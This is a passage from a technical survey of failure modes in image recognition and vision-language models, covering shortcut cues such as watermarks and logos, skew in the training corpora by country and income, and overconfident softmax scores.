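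MeasureBench supports part of this explanation. Sellers don't photograph pressure gauges or ammeters at a customary reading, yet models read dials of all kinds badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 18 models, gave the right unit for 96.2% of all photographs but read only 31.5% of the photographed dials correctly. Models' wrong readings were often off by a single tick mark. Step-by-step instructions on how to read each instrument raised Gemini's overall score by only 1.6 points, which suggests that its errors came from poor perception of detail rather than unfamiliarity with the procedure.

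Some models, however, judge direction well when the differences are large. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how accurately four commercial models named the direction of symbols on eye-test-style charts. In July 2026, with the models in their fast modes, accuracy was 97.0% for GPT, 76.3% for Claude, 64.1% for Grok and 43.0% for Gemini. When the models reasoned before answering, Grok reached 96.6% and Gemini 64.4%. A general inability to see which way things point therefore can't explain every model's trouble with clocks. But reading a clock to the minute requires distinguishing positions of the minute hand only 6 degrees apart, which takes much more precision than naming a symbol's direction.

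Poor judgement of angles also fails to explain why the errors concentrate on one time. A model that misjudged angles but had no bias towards particular times would spread its errors around the dial. But GPT-5 gave the same one of 720 possible times for a fifth of the photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for nearly three-quarters of them.

However, the 10:10 default accounts for only some of the mistakes. If GPT-5's accuracy on clocks was close to the 18.3% it averaged on photographed dials, "10:10" made up about a quarter of its wrong answers. Most likely, the two explanations combine as evidence and a prior do in Bayes' rule. A model that perceives images poorly gets little evidence from the picture, so its skewed training data determines which wrong answer it is likely to give.

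### Round numbers, logos and pizzas

Lin and colleagues found a similar default on other instruments. The correct readings in MeasureBench are spread fairly smoothly, but the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 models answered with multiples of ten far too often. Letting the models reason first did not remove the pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that round numbers are more common in the training data. The models may also be reading off the nearest number printed on the dial, which is often a multiple of ten.

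*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test that requires no fine judgement of angles. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked models to count the stripes or legs. Average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of picture, which also included board games and optical illusions. Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on what the image showed, raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Writing "Adidas" in the picture made the results worse.

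A model that answers "three" for an ordinary Adidas logo may have counted the stripes or relied on what it learned about the brand, and only an altered logo can show which. The test doesn't show how the model learned to expect three stripes, though. A model can learn that dogs have four legs from text or from photographs in which almost every dog has four. If the expectation comes mainly from text, photographs of three-legged dogs might not be enough to correct it.

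Generators also have trouble with altered amounts of food. Güzelant and colleagues asked the same four older models to draw a given fraction of a pizza, pie or other round object. The models often drew the whole object or a conventional slice. About 20% of the pictures were within 10 percentage points of the requested amount, roughly the same as if the models had drawn random amounts, and the correlation between the requested and drawn fractions was close to zero. Photographs of whole pizzas and pizzas missing a slice are common, but people have little reason to photograph exactly two-fifths of a pizza and state the fraction in the caption.

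## Watermarks, backgrounds and companion objects as false cues

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training corpus but is not part of the object. The colour grading in the milling-tool catalogue was one. Photographs from a single seller often share other cues, such as a watermark, a border or a mannequin. If the seller sells only one kind of object, all of these cues predict that object's label.

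### How a shortcut forms

A network can lower its errors by detecting a mark that appears on only a fifth of a category's pictures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 categories of 1,300 pictures each. A watermark appears on 260 of the pictures of cartons (cardboard boxes) and on 130 of the roughly 1.3 million other pictures, so two-thirds of the marked pictures show cartons. By detecting the mark, a network can raise its chance of naming a marked picture correctly from 0.1% to 67% without using any feature of the cardboard.

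A model can learn a shortcut even when the object alone would be enough to classify the image. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) show this in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* with a simple classifier that draws a line between two groups of points. They shifted some points in one group sideways but kept them on the correct side of the original line. Training tilted the line anyway, because the shift also helped to tell the groups apart.

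They then trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. For each network they picked a different digit and coloured a fifth of its training examples. All ten scored about 99% on a test with the same mix of colours. When every test digit had the colour, at least five of the networks got fewer than 30% right, and they often answered with the digit that had the colour in training. Some of the others were much less affected. The same flaw in the data therefore doesn't always produce a strong shortcut, and the ordinary test didn't show which networks had one.

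Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an image classifier relied on a source tag printed on some horse photographs in Pascal VOC 2007, a research collection. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisited the case with another method, which highlighted the watermark in one photograph and the rider in another.

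### The carton case

Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the characters name a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has this watermark. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, recognised only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of pictures across all categories.

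Anders and colleagues found the mark by examining a network's decisions, since nobody could inspect over a million photographs by eye. Their method works backwards from the network's score for a category, dividing it among the pixels to produce a heatmap of the areas that contributed most. Software then groups the heatmaps for each category. A group far from the rest suggests that the network recognises those pictures differently, and a person checks what they have in common.

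For cartons, the method picked out the Chinese characters and a small mark in Latin letters in the bottom right corner. In other categories it found:

- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles
- a watermark on garbage trucks
- a grey border and a watermark on mountain bikes
- the same computer-drawn laptop on a white background, with different patterns on its lid

The method can miss shortcuts. When Anders and colleagues manually checked the 20 categories with the least separated groups, they still found a few suspicious cues.

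Both teams then added the Chinese characters to other pictures. Anders and colleagues continued training one version of a network on the original pictures from 100 categories, and another after adding the characters to pictures from all the categories. The second version did clearly better on test pictures that all had the characters, and no worse on ordinary ones. The Latin mark, which comes from the trading site Alibaba, hardly affected either version. It appears in many ImageNet categories, so it is little help in identifying a picture's category.

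Li and colleagues put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, on every picture in the validation set. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average, but accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Main training images | Accuracy without the mark | Change with the mark, all categories | Change with the mark, cartons |
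|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| SWAG, largest version | 3.6 billion from Instagram | 88.5% | −3.1 | +18 |
| CLIP, large | OpenAI's private corpus | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP, large | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP, huge | LAION's 2 billion English pairs | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

The rise on cartons is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because writing across a picture should make the object harder to recognise. But the validation set has only 50 pictures per category, so each carton picture accounts for two percentage points. CLIP's 12-point rise amounts to six pictures, and the differences between the CLIP models are too small to mean much.

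The overall fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The English word "shortcut" also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, by 6.4 points, while raising its accuracy on cartons by only 8 points, so some of the loss probably comes from having any text across the picture. The Chinese watermark also caused errors other than mistaking pictures for cartons. It raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which is far too little to account for a loss of 26.7 points.

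Other categories that respond to Chinese text could explain much of the rest. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random strings of seven characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how reliably each category's score separated marked pictures from unmarked ones. Across 20 networks, the categories whose scores rose most reliably with Chinese text included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", plausibly because sellers of these goods mark their photographs with Chinese text. In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 category scores shifted noticeably up or down.

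The problem can spread to new models, since developers often keep most of an ImageNet network and retrain only its last layer for another task. Bykov and colleagues did this with a new set of 256 categories and found that the outputs for some of them also responded to Chinese text. Leaving out the 0.5% of features most sensitive to such text greatly reduced the effect, and leaving out even 10% made no significant difference to accuracy.

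Training on a much larger corpus reduced the carton shortcut but did not remove it. Li and colleagues found carton pictures with the same kind of watermark in LAION, which would explain why CLIP responds to it too. Gathering more carton pictures from the web also brings in more from carton factories.

### Apples, sharks and logos

A classifier can learn a shortcut from a small share of a category's pictures. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier assign high confidence to a different category. When they changed a picture of a bell pepper so that it would be classified as a Granny Smith apple, shapes like lettering appeared. Among the roughly 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smiths, they found 90 with watermarks, including 53 (about 4% of the category) from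 the stock-photo company iStockphoto.

Researchers added the iStockphoto watermark to test pictures from every category. Of the pictures that ResNet-50 labelled "Granny Smith", the share that really were Granny Smiths fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. For a much stronger network that had also trained on 300 million private Google images, the share fell from 90.3% to 68.3%. The stronger network still recognised 93.3% of the real Granny Smiths, so the watermark did its harm by making the network label other objects "Granny Smith".

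The same method revealed a shortcut for white sharks. When the team changed a picture of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but changing it towards "white shark" produced a grid of bars. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. The team did not measure how many recognition errors the cages cause, so this case is less well established than the apple case.

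Logos can also mislead contrastive models such as CLIP. For *SLANT* (2024), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues collected about 87,000 logos from the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions. They pasted each logo into the top left corner of a set of pictures and counted how often CLIP gave a chosen answer, such as "traffic light". After removing logos that showed the object itself, they kept the 50 most effective for each answer. Pasting up to four of these into ImageNet pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy substantially, and in some cases almost all of its answers naming the chosen object were wrong.

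When CLIP classified photographs of faces using pairs of opposites such as "greedy" and "generous", certain other logos raised the share of negative answers to nearly 100%. The same effect appeared in LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its visual encoder. Logos chosen in the same way also made content-moderation systems built on CLIP less accurate.

We can infer little from these results about how often logos cause errors in practice, because Qraitem and colleagues searched for the most harmful logos, and logos picked at random had little effect. It is also unclear whether every case stems from the training corpus. The Apple logo probably appears with iPods on many web pages, but some of the "traffic light" logos just contained red, yellow and green. CLIP could have confused those with traffic lights without having seen the two together.

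The team tried two remedies, averaging CLIP's answers over ten crops of each picture and covering any logos that a detector found. Both helped, but accuracy often stayed well below its original level. Cropping generally worked better for objects, and covering worked better for memes, where a crop can cut off text that the model needs.

### Companion objects

A mug often appears with coffee, a spoon or a saucer. Counting how often two words share a caption is a poor measure of how closely they go together, because two common words will often meet by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

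PMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of captions that contain x, p(y) is the share that contain y, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. If the words were unrelated, p(x, y) would equal p(x) × p(y), and the PMI would be the logarithm of 1, which is 0.

Suppose a corpus has 10 million captions, with "mug" in 10,000 of them and "coffee" and "beach" in 100,000 each. If the words occurred independently, "mug" would appear with each of the other two in about 100 captions.

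| Pair | Captions expected by chance | Actual captions | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mug, coffee | 100 | 5,000 | 3.9 |
| mug, beach | 100 | 10 | −2.3 |

In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) for pairs of the 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M's captions. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each combining an ImageNet category with something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the category.

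The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the most usual pairings than for the 5% with the least usual. The 0.97 must describe averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI, because a single answer is either right or wrong and could not follow PMI that closely. The correlation shows that accuracy rises steadily with PMI, but the 14-point difference is a better measure of how much the pairing matters.

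Image generators also learn from web pictures, so one could draw a mug on a beach less well than a mug beside a coffee pot. CLIP would then do worse on unusual pairings because the pictures were worse. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie ran a second test. They pasted a small generated object into real ImageNet photographs and tested CLIP only on the real object. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points, so the effect does not depend on how well a generator draws the main object.

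PMI corrects for each word's frequency, so these gaps are separate from the effect of category frequency. A corpus may contain a million mugs, and CLIP may still recognise a mug less reliably when it is next to something rarely seen with mugs. Covering every pairing isn't practical, because 21,718 words form about 236 million pairs and LAION-400M has only 400 million captions.

Larger models barely reduced the gap. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, it was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Training CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap from 10 points to 1 on new photographs of the same kind, but made hardly any difference on the fully generated pictures. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects, but not unusual companion objects in general.

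LLaVA showed a similar pattern. On two standard sets of questions about pictures, a version built on a LAION-trained CLIP was 15 points more accurate when the words in the question and answer had the highest PMI than when they had the lowest. For a version built on OpenAI's CLIP, the gaps were 10 and 13 points, even though Qu and Xie again calculated PMI from LAION's captions. OpenAI's private corpus probably has many of the same usual and unusual pairings. These results are less clear-cut than CLIP's, because questions about unusual combinations may be harder in other ways.

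### When context is legitimate evidence

Context is sometimes a valid cue. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, split one network's score for "basketball" into contributions from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A person watching a blurry video would also use the court to help identify the ball. Similarly, Bykov and colleagues found that Latin letters raised the scores for "web site" and "book jacket", which usually contain text.

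Anders and colleagues accept that whether a cue is false depends on what people expect of the model and on knowledge of the subject. It also depends on where the model will be used. A cage is fair evidence of a white shark in pictures from a dive boat, but footage from a drone that helps lifeguards watch a beach will never show one.

A test can show whether context helps or harms a model by changing the context while keeping the object the same. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset for this purpose by pasting cut-out photographs of cars onto backgrounds, each with another object beside the car. The network had to classify each car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a pickup truck. In training, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban companion object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds, such as forest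 roads, and country companions, such as cows, in the same proportions. Both cues were wrong in only 20 of the 8,000 pictures (0.25%).

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% when backgrounds and companion objects appeared in the same mix as in training. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong for the car, and by 11.2 when only the companion object was. When both were wrong, they usually outweighed the car itself, and accuracy fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

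Li and colleagues also trained a network with backgrounds and companion objects swapped between the two types of car. It scored 96.7% on the training mix and 90.8% when both cues were wrong. Relying on context therefore raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.9 points on the training mix and lowered it by 62.4 points when both cues were wrong. If all other pictures followed the training mix, the ordinary network would be more accurate overall only when both cues were wrong in fewer than about 1.4% of pictures. The correlations in UrbanCars are artificially strong, so this figure doesn't apply to other tasks, but the same calculation would work for any cue that testers can switch.

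The other way to find harm is to test pictures that contain the cue but not the object, as Boreiko and colleagues did by putting the iStockphoto mark on pictures of things other than apples. Without such pictures, a result can be ambiguous. Qu and Xie found that, on questions where "yes" was correct, LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the things in the question usually occur together. They interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, but LLaVA might have recognised familiar combinations better. Only questions with the answer "no" could rule that out.

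### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the arcade game Whac-A-Mole because stopping a network from relying on one false cue can make it rely more on another. They tested a method on UrbanCars that gives more weight in training to the groups with the most errors. Someone has to label the cue in every training picture to form these groups. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network lost when one cue was wrong.

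| Cues labelled in training | Loss with wrong background | Loss with wrong companion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Companion only | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Fixing only one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. This is probably because, once a network can no longer rely on the background, the companion object is the next easiest way to lower its errors.

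The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures with altered backgrounds made it less dependent on backgrounds, but the Chinese watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. The test had only 50 cartons, so this difference amounts to three pictures.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that finding shortcuts automatically is impossible in general without extra information, because two different accounts of which cue is stable can fit the same training data equally well. Editing the pictures, for example by removing watermarks or replacing backgrounds, supplies some of that information, but only about the cues that someone thought to edit.

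*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a model that passes a test for a known shortcut may still rely on an unknown one. For example, a network that ignores factory watermarks could still be identifying cartons by the warehouse floor.

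## Differences by country and income

The word "stove" covers both an electric hob in a fitted kitchen and a clay hearth on a floor. IEEE Spectrum published photographs of household stoves so unlike one another that a typical recogniser would probably struggle to identify them all. A training set can therefore include many photographs of stoves and still miss most of the kinds that people cook on.

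*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognisers on a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal with a monthly income of $288. All six returned "food" as their first label, and their other labels included cheese, burger and spam. For soap in a British home with a monthly income of $1,890, most returned labels for things found in a bathroom, and one returned "soap dispenser".

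Some categories vary with income much more than others. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) had people record how household photographs differed from typical examples of each category. Roofs, ceilings and floors were among the categories that differed most between poor and rich homes, while pens and phones hardly differed.

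### Finding the country in a caption

Web images rarely come with a reliable record of their origin, but many captions mention a place. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (February 2026) used those mentions to estimate where the images in three English-language corpora came from: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned-up release of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions. For each of 20 everyday things, including houses, kitchens, cars, roads and wedding dresses, they sampled up to a million captions from each corpus.

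A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first picked out place names in each caption. Software then looked up the closest matches in GeoNames, a large database of places. The model used the matches and the caption to choose a country, which helps with names such as Cambridge, a city in both Britain and the United States. Finally, a classifier discarded pictures that did not show the thing being studied, such as a family photograph captioned "at our house".

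On 5,000 hand-labelled captions, 91% of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Yemen and Tajikistan. Failure to recognise obscure place names is therefore unlikely to explain much of the imbalance in the results.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the located samples. Africa supplied 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three corpora.

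A country's number of pictures correlated strongly (0.82) with its gross domestic product (GDP). In Re-LAION, the correlation was much weaker with population (0.26) and with GDP per person (0.22). The size of a country's economy apparently matters more than how rich its people are, so a small, rich country can have few pictures.

Some countries have more houses or beaches than others, so pictures of them should not be split evenly between countries. For eight of the 20 things, Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION with outside statistics. They called a country underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real share. On average, 33.8% of countries were underrepresented, and for houses 47.5% were.

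Language explains part of the geographic skew. South America's share of Re-LAION's Spanish captions was 26.4%, so a developer who keeps only English captions also discards many of the pictures from some regions.

### More pictures do not reliably bring more variety

Basu and colleagues also measured how varied each country's pictures were. They used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains:

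Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table that gives the similarity of every pair of pictures, with each entry divided by the number of pictures. If 100 pictures fall into four equal groups, with identical pictures inside each group and nothing in common between groups, the score is 4.

Across countries, the correlation between the number of pictures and their variety averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because its pictures mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. In Re-LAION, the relationship also depends on the subject.

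| Subject | Captions that name no place | Correlation between number and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 16.8% | 0.44 |
| Flag | 19.8% | 0.53 |
| House | 37.1% | 0.28 |
| Car | 66.8% | 0.80 |
| Kitchen | 83.0% | 0.36 |
| Living room | 84.8% | 0.51 |

For houses, the number of pictures a country has is a poor predictor of how varied they are. The measure of variety relies on similarity between CLIP embeddings, so if CLIP is poor at telling apart houses of a kind it has rarely seen, the measure will underestimate how varied those houses are.

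A more serious limit is that the method counts only captions that name a place, and 55% to 58% of the captions in the three corpora name none (middle column). It has the least data on the insides of homes, where objects may differ most with income. The pictures it leaves out probably also differ from the rest in their mix of countries, because some kinds of pictures, such as hotel advertisements, need a location in the caption and others, such as advertisements for kitchen cabinets, don't.

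### A second count, in five corpora

In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (October 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei published a broader but simpler count. They searched the captions and other text in five corpora for 3,413 names of countries, nationalities and cities. When a text mentioned several countries, they assigned it to the one with the strongest evidence, giving a country's name more weight than a city's.

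The United States came first in four of the corpora, with 13.6% to 21.2% of the texts that Nayeem and Rafiei could assign to a country. The correlation between a country's share of these texts and its share of world GDP averaged 0.78, close to Basu and colleagues' figure. Nayeem and Rafiei also compared English captions and descriptions from Wikipedia with a balanced sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The American share was 20.0% in the English texts and 8.5% in the other sample, where the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5%.

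Some of the details are less convincing. In the 12-million-image version of Conceptual Captions, Iceland came first with 10.2%, just ahead of the United States. Basu and colleagues found that the United States and the United Kingdom led in the same corpus, so Iceland's lead may come from repeated content or the captioning style of the websites involved. The results for RedCaps, a corpus of Reddit posts, appear to rest on a small sample, with only two texts each for China, Germany and India.

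Both studies measure which places the text mentions, not where the photographs were taken. A photograph taken in Texas but described as a "French kitchen" would count towards France. DeVries and colleagues came closer to the real locations by looking up where Flickr users had taken the pictures included in ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages. Their maps show too few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. This evidence covers only the Flickr pictures in older research datasets.

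### Dollar Street and GeoDE

To test whether the imbalance affects recognition, researchers need photographs of the same categories from many kinds of home, which Dollar Street provides. Its photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and took pictures of 135 categories, such as toothbrushes, spices and toilets. Each picture is labeled with the household's country and monthly consumption in dollars, adjusted for local prices.

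In 2019, DeVries and colleagues used 117 of the categories to test five commercial recognition services and one network trained on public data. An answer counted as correct if human judges thought any of the system's top five labels matched the category. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern, so it was not due to any single company's training data.

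GeoDE, a newer collection, has about 61,000 photographs covering 40 categories. People in six regions took them in their own surroundings. The collection records the region but is not organised by income.

### Did better models close the gap?

Progress on standard tests at first seemed to widen the gap. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on both collections. For each extra point on ImageNet, the models gained about 1.4 points on average on three harder tests, including ObjectNet, but only 0.5 on Dollar Street. Accuracy on Dollar Street's European pictures rose almost twice as fast as on its African ones, and the gap between the two was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest.

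The tripling sounds worse than it is, because a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the gaps were much smaller, at 5.0 and 6.5 points, and showed no clear trend as models improved.

More recent results from Meta suggest the opposite. The table shows the accuracy on Dollar Street that *DINOv3* reports for DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2 and an older model, SEERv2.

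| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 90.7% |

The scoring follows *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). A picture counts as a hit if the right category is among the model's top five predictions, and each household's average counts equally, no matter how many pictures the household has.

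From SEERv2 to DINOv3, the gap between high- and low-income homes shrank from 26.9 to 21.3 points. But the better models had little room left to improve on high-income homes. Although DINOv3 did better than SEERv2 on low-income homes, the difference in errors did not shrink in relative terms. SEERv2 missed 3.0 times as many pictures from low-income homes as from high-income ones, and DINOv3 missed 3.3 times as many.

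Google's SigLIP 2 had more room to improve, because even its best version reached only 57.2% on Dollar Street as a whole. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, trained it on a collection of 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages, and took a tenth of the training pairs from non-English pages. They also tested its predecessor, SigLIP. The largest difference in accuracy between income groups was 28 to 33 points for the various versions of SigLIP 2. Compared with SigLIP models of the same size and image resolution, it was only 0.2 to 1.6 points smaller. (The later discussion of more data covers *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), which includes the same tests.)

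SigLIP 2 was better than SigLIP at identifying where a picture came from. After ten examples per region, one version placed 44.4% of GeoDE's pictures in the right region, compared with 36.2% for the matching SigLIP. This improvement did little to help it name objects in poor homes.

Every version of SigLIP 2 scored above 90% on GeoDE's objects. The lower score on Dollar Street suggests that the problem is further from solved than a developer could reasonably conclude from GeoDE alone, although Dollar Street's larger set of categories and some doubtful labels also affect its score.

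*STAMP* (September 2026), a paper on predicting how well models cope with new conditions, provides a little evidence from 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models that its method rated more highly gained more points on high-income homes than on low-income ones. The sample had no homes with incomes below $210 a month, so it left out the poorest, where the gap is likely to be largest.

DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are encoders, so these scores don't show how well a complete multimodal language model would do. Such a model might use information from its language model, such as the fact that people cool food in clay pots, to interpret an unfamiliar kitchen.

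### Country or income?

Comparing Africa with Europe on Dollar Street mixes the effect of region with the effect of income. By Gustafson and colleagues' count, 55% of the African pictures come from low-income homes and none of the European ones do. If DINOv3's accuracy depended only on income, the slice formula from the start of this report would put it at roughly 77% for Africa and 88% for Europe, given each region's mix of homes. The real figures are 76.7% and 90.7%, so income alone could account for about 11 points of the 14-point gap.

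This is only an estimate, since more than half of the low-income pictures are African and any difficulty specific to Africa would show up as an effect of income. But DeVries and colleagues also concluded that income itself matters. If GeoDE's contributors were mostly better off, this would help explain why its gaps are so small. If income matters, adding pictures from Nairobi hotels and estate agents to a corpus would do little for poor households.

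### Other explanations for the gap

Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.05) between a picture's resolution and whether models recognised what it showed. Worse photographs from poor households might still explain some of the models' errors, because resolution is a narrow measure of quality and a high-resolution picture can be too dark to make out.

The number of training pictures per category also explained little of the variation in accuracy. For models trained on a large version of ImageNet, its correlation with accuracy on Dollar Street was below 0.25. This fits the idea that the problem comes from differences within categories.

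The wording of the labels is a more serious alternative explanation for these differences in accuracy. Dollar Street sometimes names an object by its purpose, so pots that a family uses to keep things cool can be labelled "refrigerator". A model that answers "pot" has identified the object correctly but is marked wrong. DeVries and colleagues add that most datasets began as lists of English words. When they searched Flickr for the same things in English and in Hindi, the pictures looked clearly different.

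Gustafson and colleagues' annotators rejected the label on 18.1% of the roughly 14,000 pictures they examined. The team then showed the disputed pictures to people in several countries. People from the picture's own region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time. This counts against the idea that outsiders misunderstand local objects, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, since even local people rejected about half of the disputed ones. Recomputing the income gap without the disputed pictures would directly test how much these labels affect it.

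Another approach is to add an object's function to its name, as in "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) compares the results with those for the name alone. Adding the function should help most when an object does a familiar job but looks unfamiliar. It can't fully make up for a bad label, such as "dishwasher" for a plastic basin.

Some objects may also be harder to photograph in poor homes, where rooms can be small and dark. To look into this, Gustafson and colleagues calculated an error ratio for each trait that their annotators had recorded:

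error ratio = (share of mistakes with the trait − share of all pictures with it) ÷ share of all pictures with it

A ratio of zero means the trait is no more common among mistakes than elsewhere. For CLIP, the ratio for unusual texture was 0.88 overall and 1.7 in low-income homes. Objects that were partly hidden or in dim light were also overrepresented among the mistakes in those homes. Annotators marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

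These ratios partly reflect the task's design. Annotators compared each picture with three typical examples, usually the ones that an ImageNet-trained network had recognised most confidently. "Unusual texture" therefore means a texture unlike those in pictures that such a network already recognises easily, so some association with errors is to be expected.

An experiment gives firmer but modest evidence that texture causes some mistakes. A ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture recognised 29.3% of the low-income pictures marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary one. Its accuracy on all pictures was only 0.8 points higher, and most of the mistakes remained.

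Dim light and clutter make any picture harder to recognise, so they probably account for part of the gap whatever the training corpus contains, but they can't easily account for all of it. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on a more representative set of pictures, and the gap between regions fell by more than two-thirds on both Dollar Street and GeoDE. The photographs were as dark and cluttered as before, so they must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects.

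## Why models stay confident about images unlike their training data

Many recognisers attach a confidence score to each answer, usually as a percentage. The score comes from the same training as the answer, and it often stays high for images unlike anything in the training corpus. Users therefore can't rely on a low score to alert them to errors such as six recognisers labelling a bar of soap in a Nepali home as food.

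### Confidence compares only the labels on offer

The softmax function turns a classifier's scores, one per label, into percentages that add up to 100%. With K labels and scores z₁ to z_K:

confidence in label k = exp(z_k) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a model can label a picture only as a mug, bowl or jug, and gives those labels scores of 6, 2 and 1. Its confidence in "mug" is the exponential of the mug score divided by the sum of all three exponentials, which is about 403.4 ÷ 413.5, or 97.6%. A picture of a door hinge with the same scores would also be labelled a mug with 97.6% confidence, because the sum includes no term for "something else".

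Softmax also discards the size of the scores and keeps only the differences between them. Scores of −4, −8 and −9 give 97.6% too. The percentage means that "mug" fits far better than "bowl" or "jug", but all three may fit badly.

CLIP can still be overconfident, even though its users can add any label they like. As *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) sets out, CLIP applies the same softmax formula to the similarities between the picture and the captions. It first multiplies these similarities by a constant. If the constant is 100, cosine similarities of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.19 again give the top label a probability of 97.6%. CLIP is this confident even though LAION-5B's makers would have discarded an English image-caption pair with a similarity of 0.24 as a mismatch.

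The model's confidence therefore depends on which labels the user lists. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) notes that a user can restrict a CLIP-type model to any subset of labels by comparing only those labels' scores. In the example above, deleting "bowl" raises the confidence in "mug" from 97.6% to 99.3%, although the picture and the model are unchanged.

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested classifiers and object detectors that take their list of possible labels as text. The models often gave a listed label to an object that was not on the list. Adding more and more labels, each of them another possible wrong answer, made the models worse both at recognising listed objects and at handling unlisted ones.

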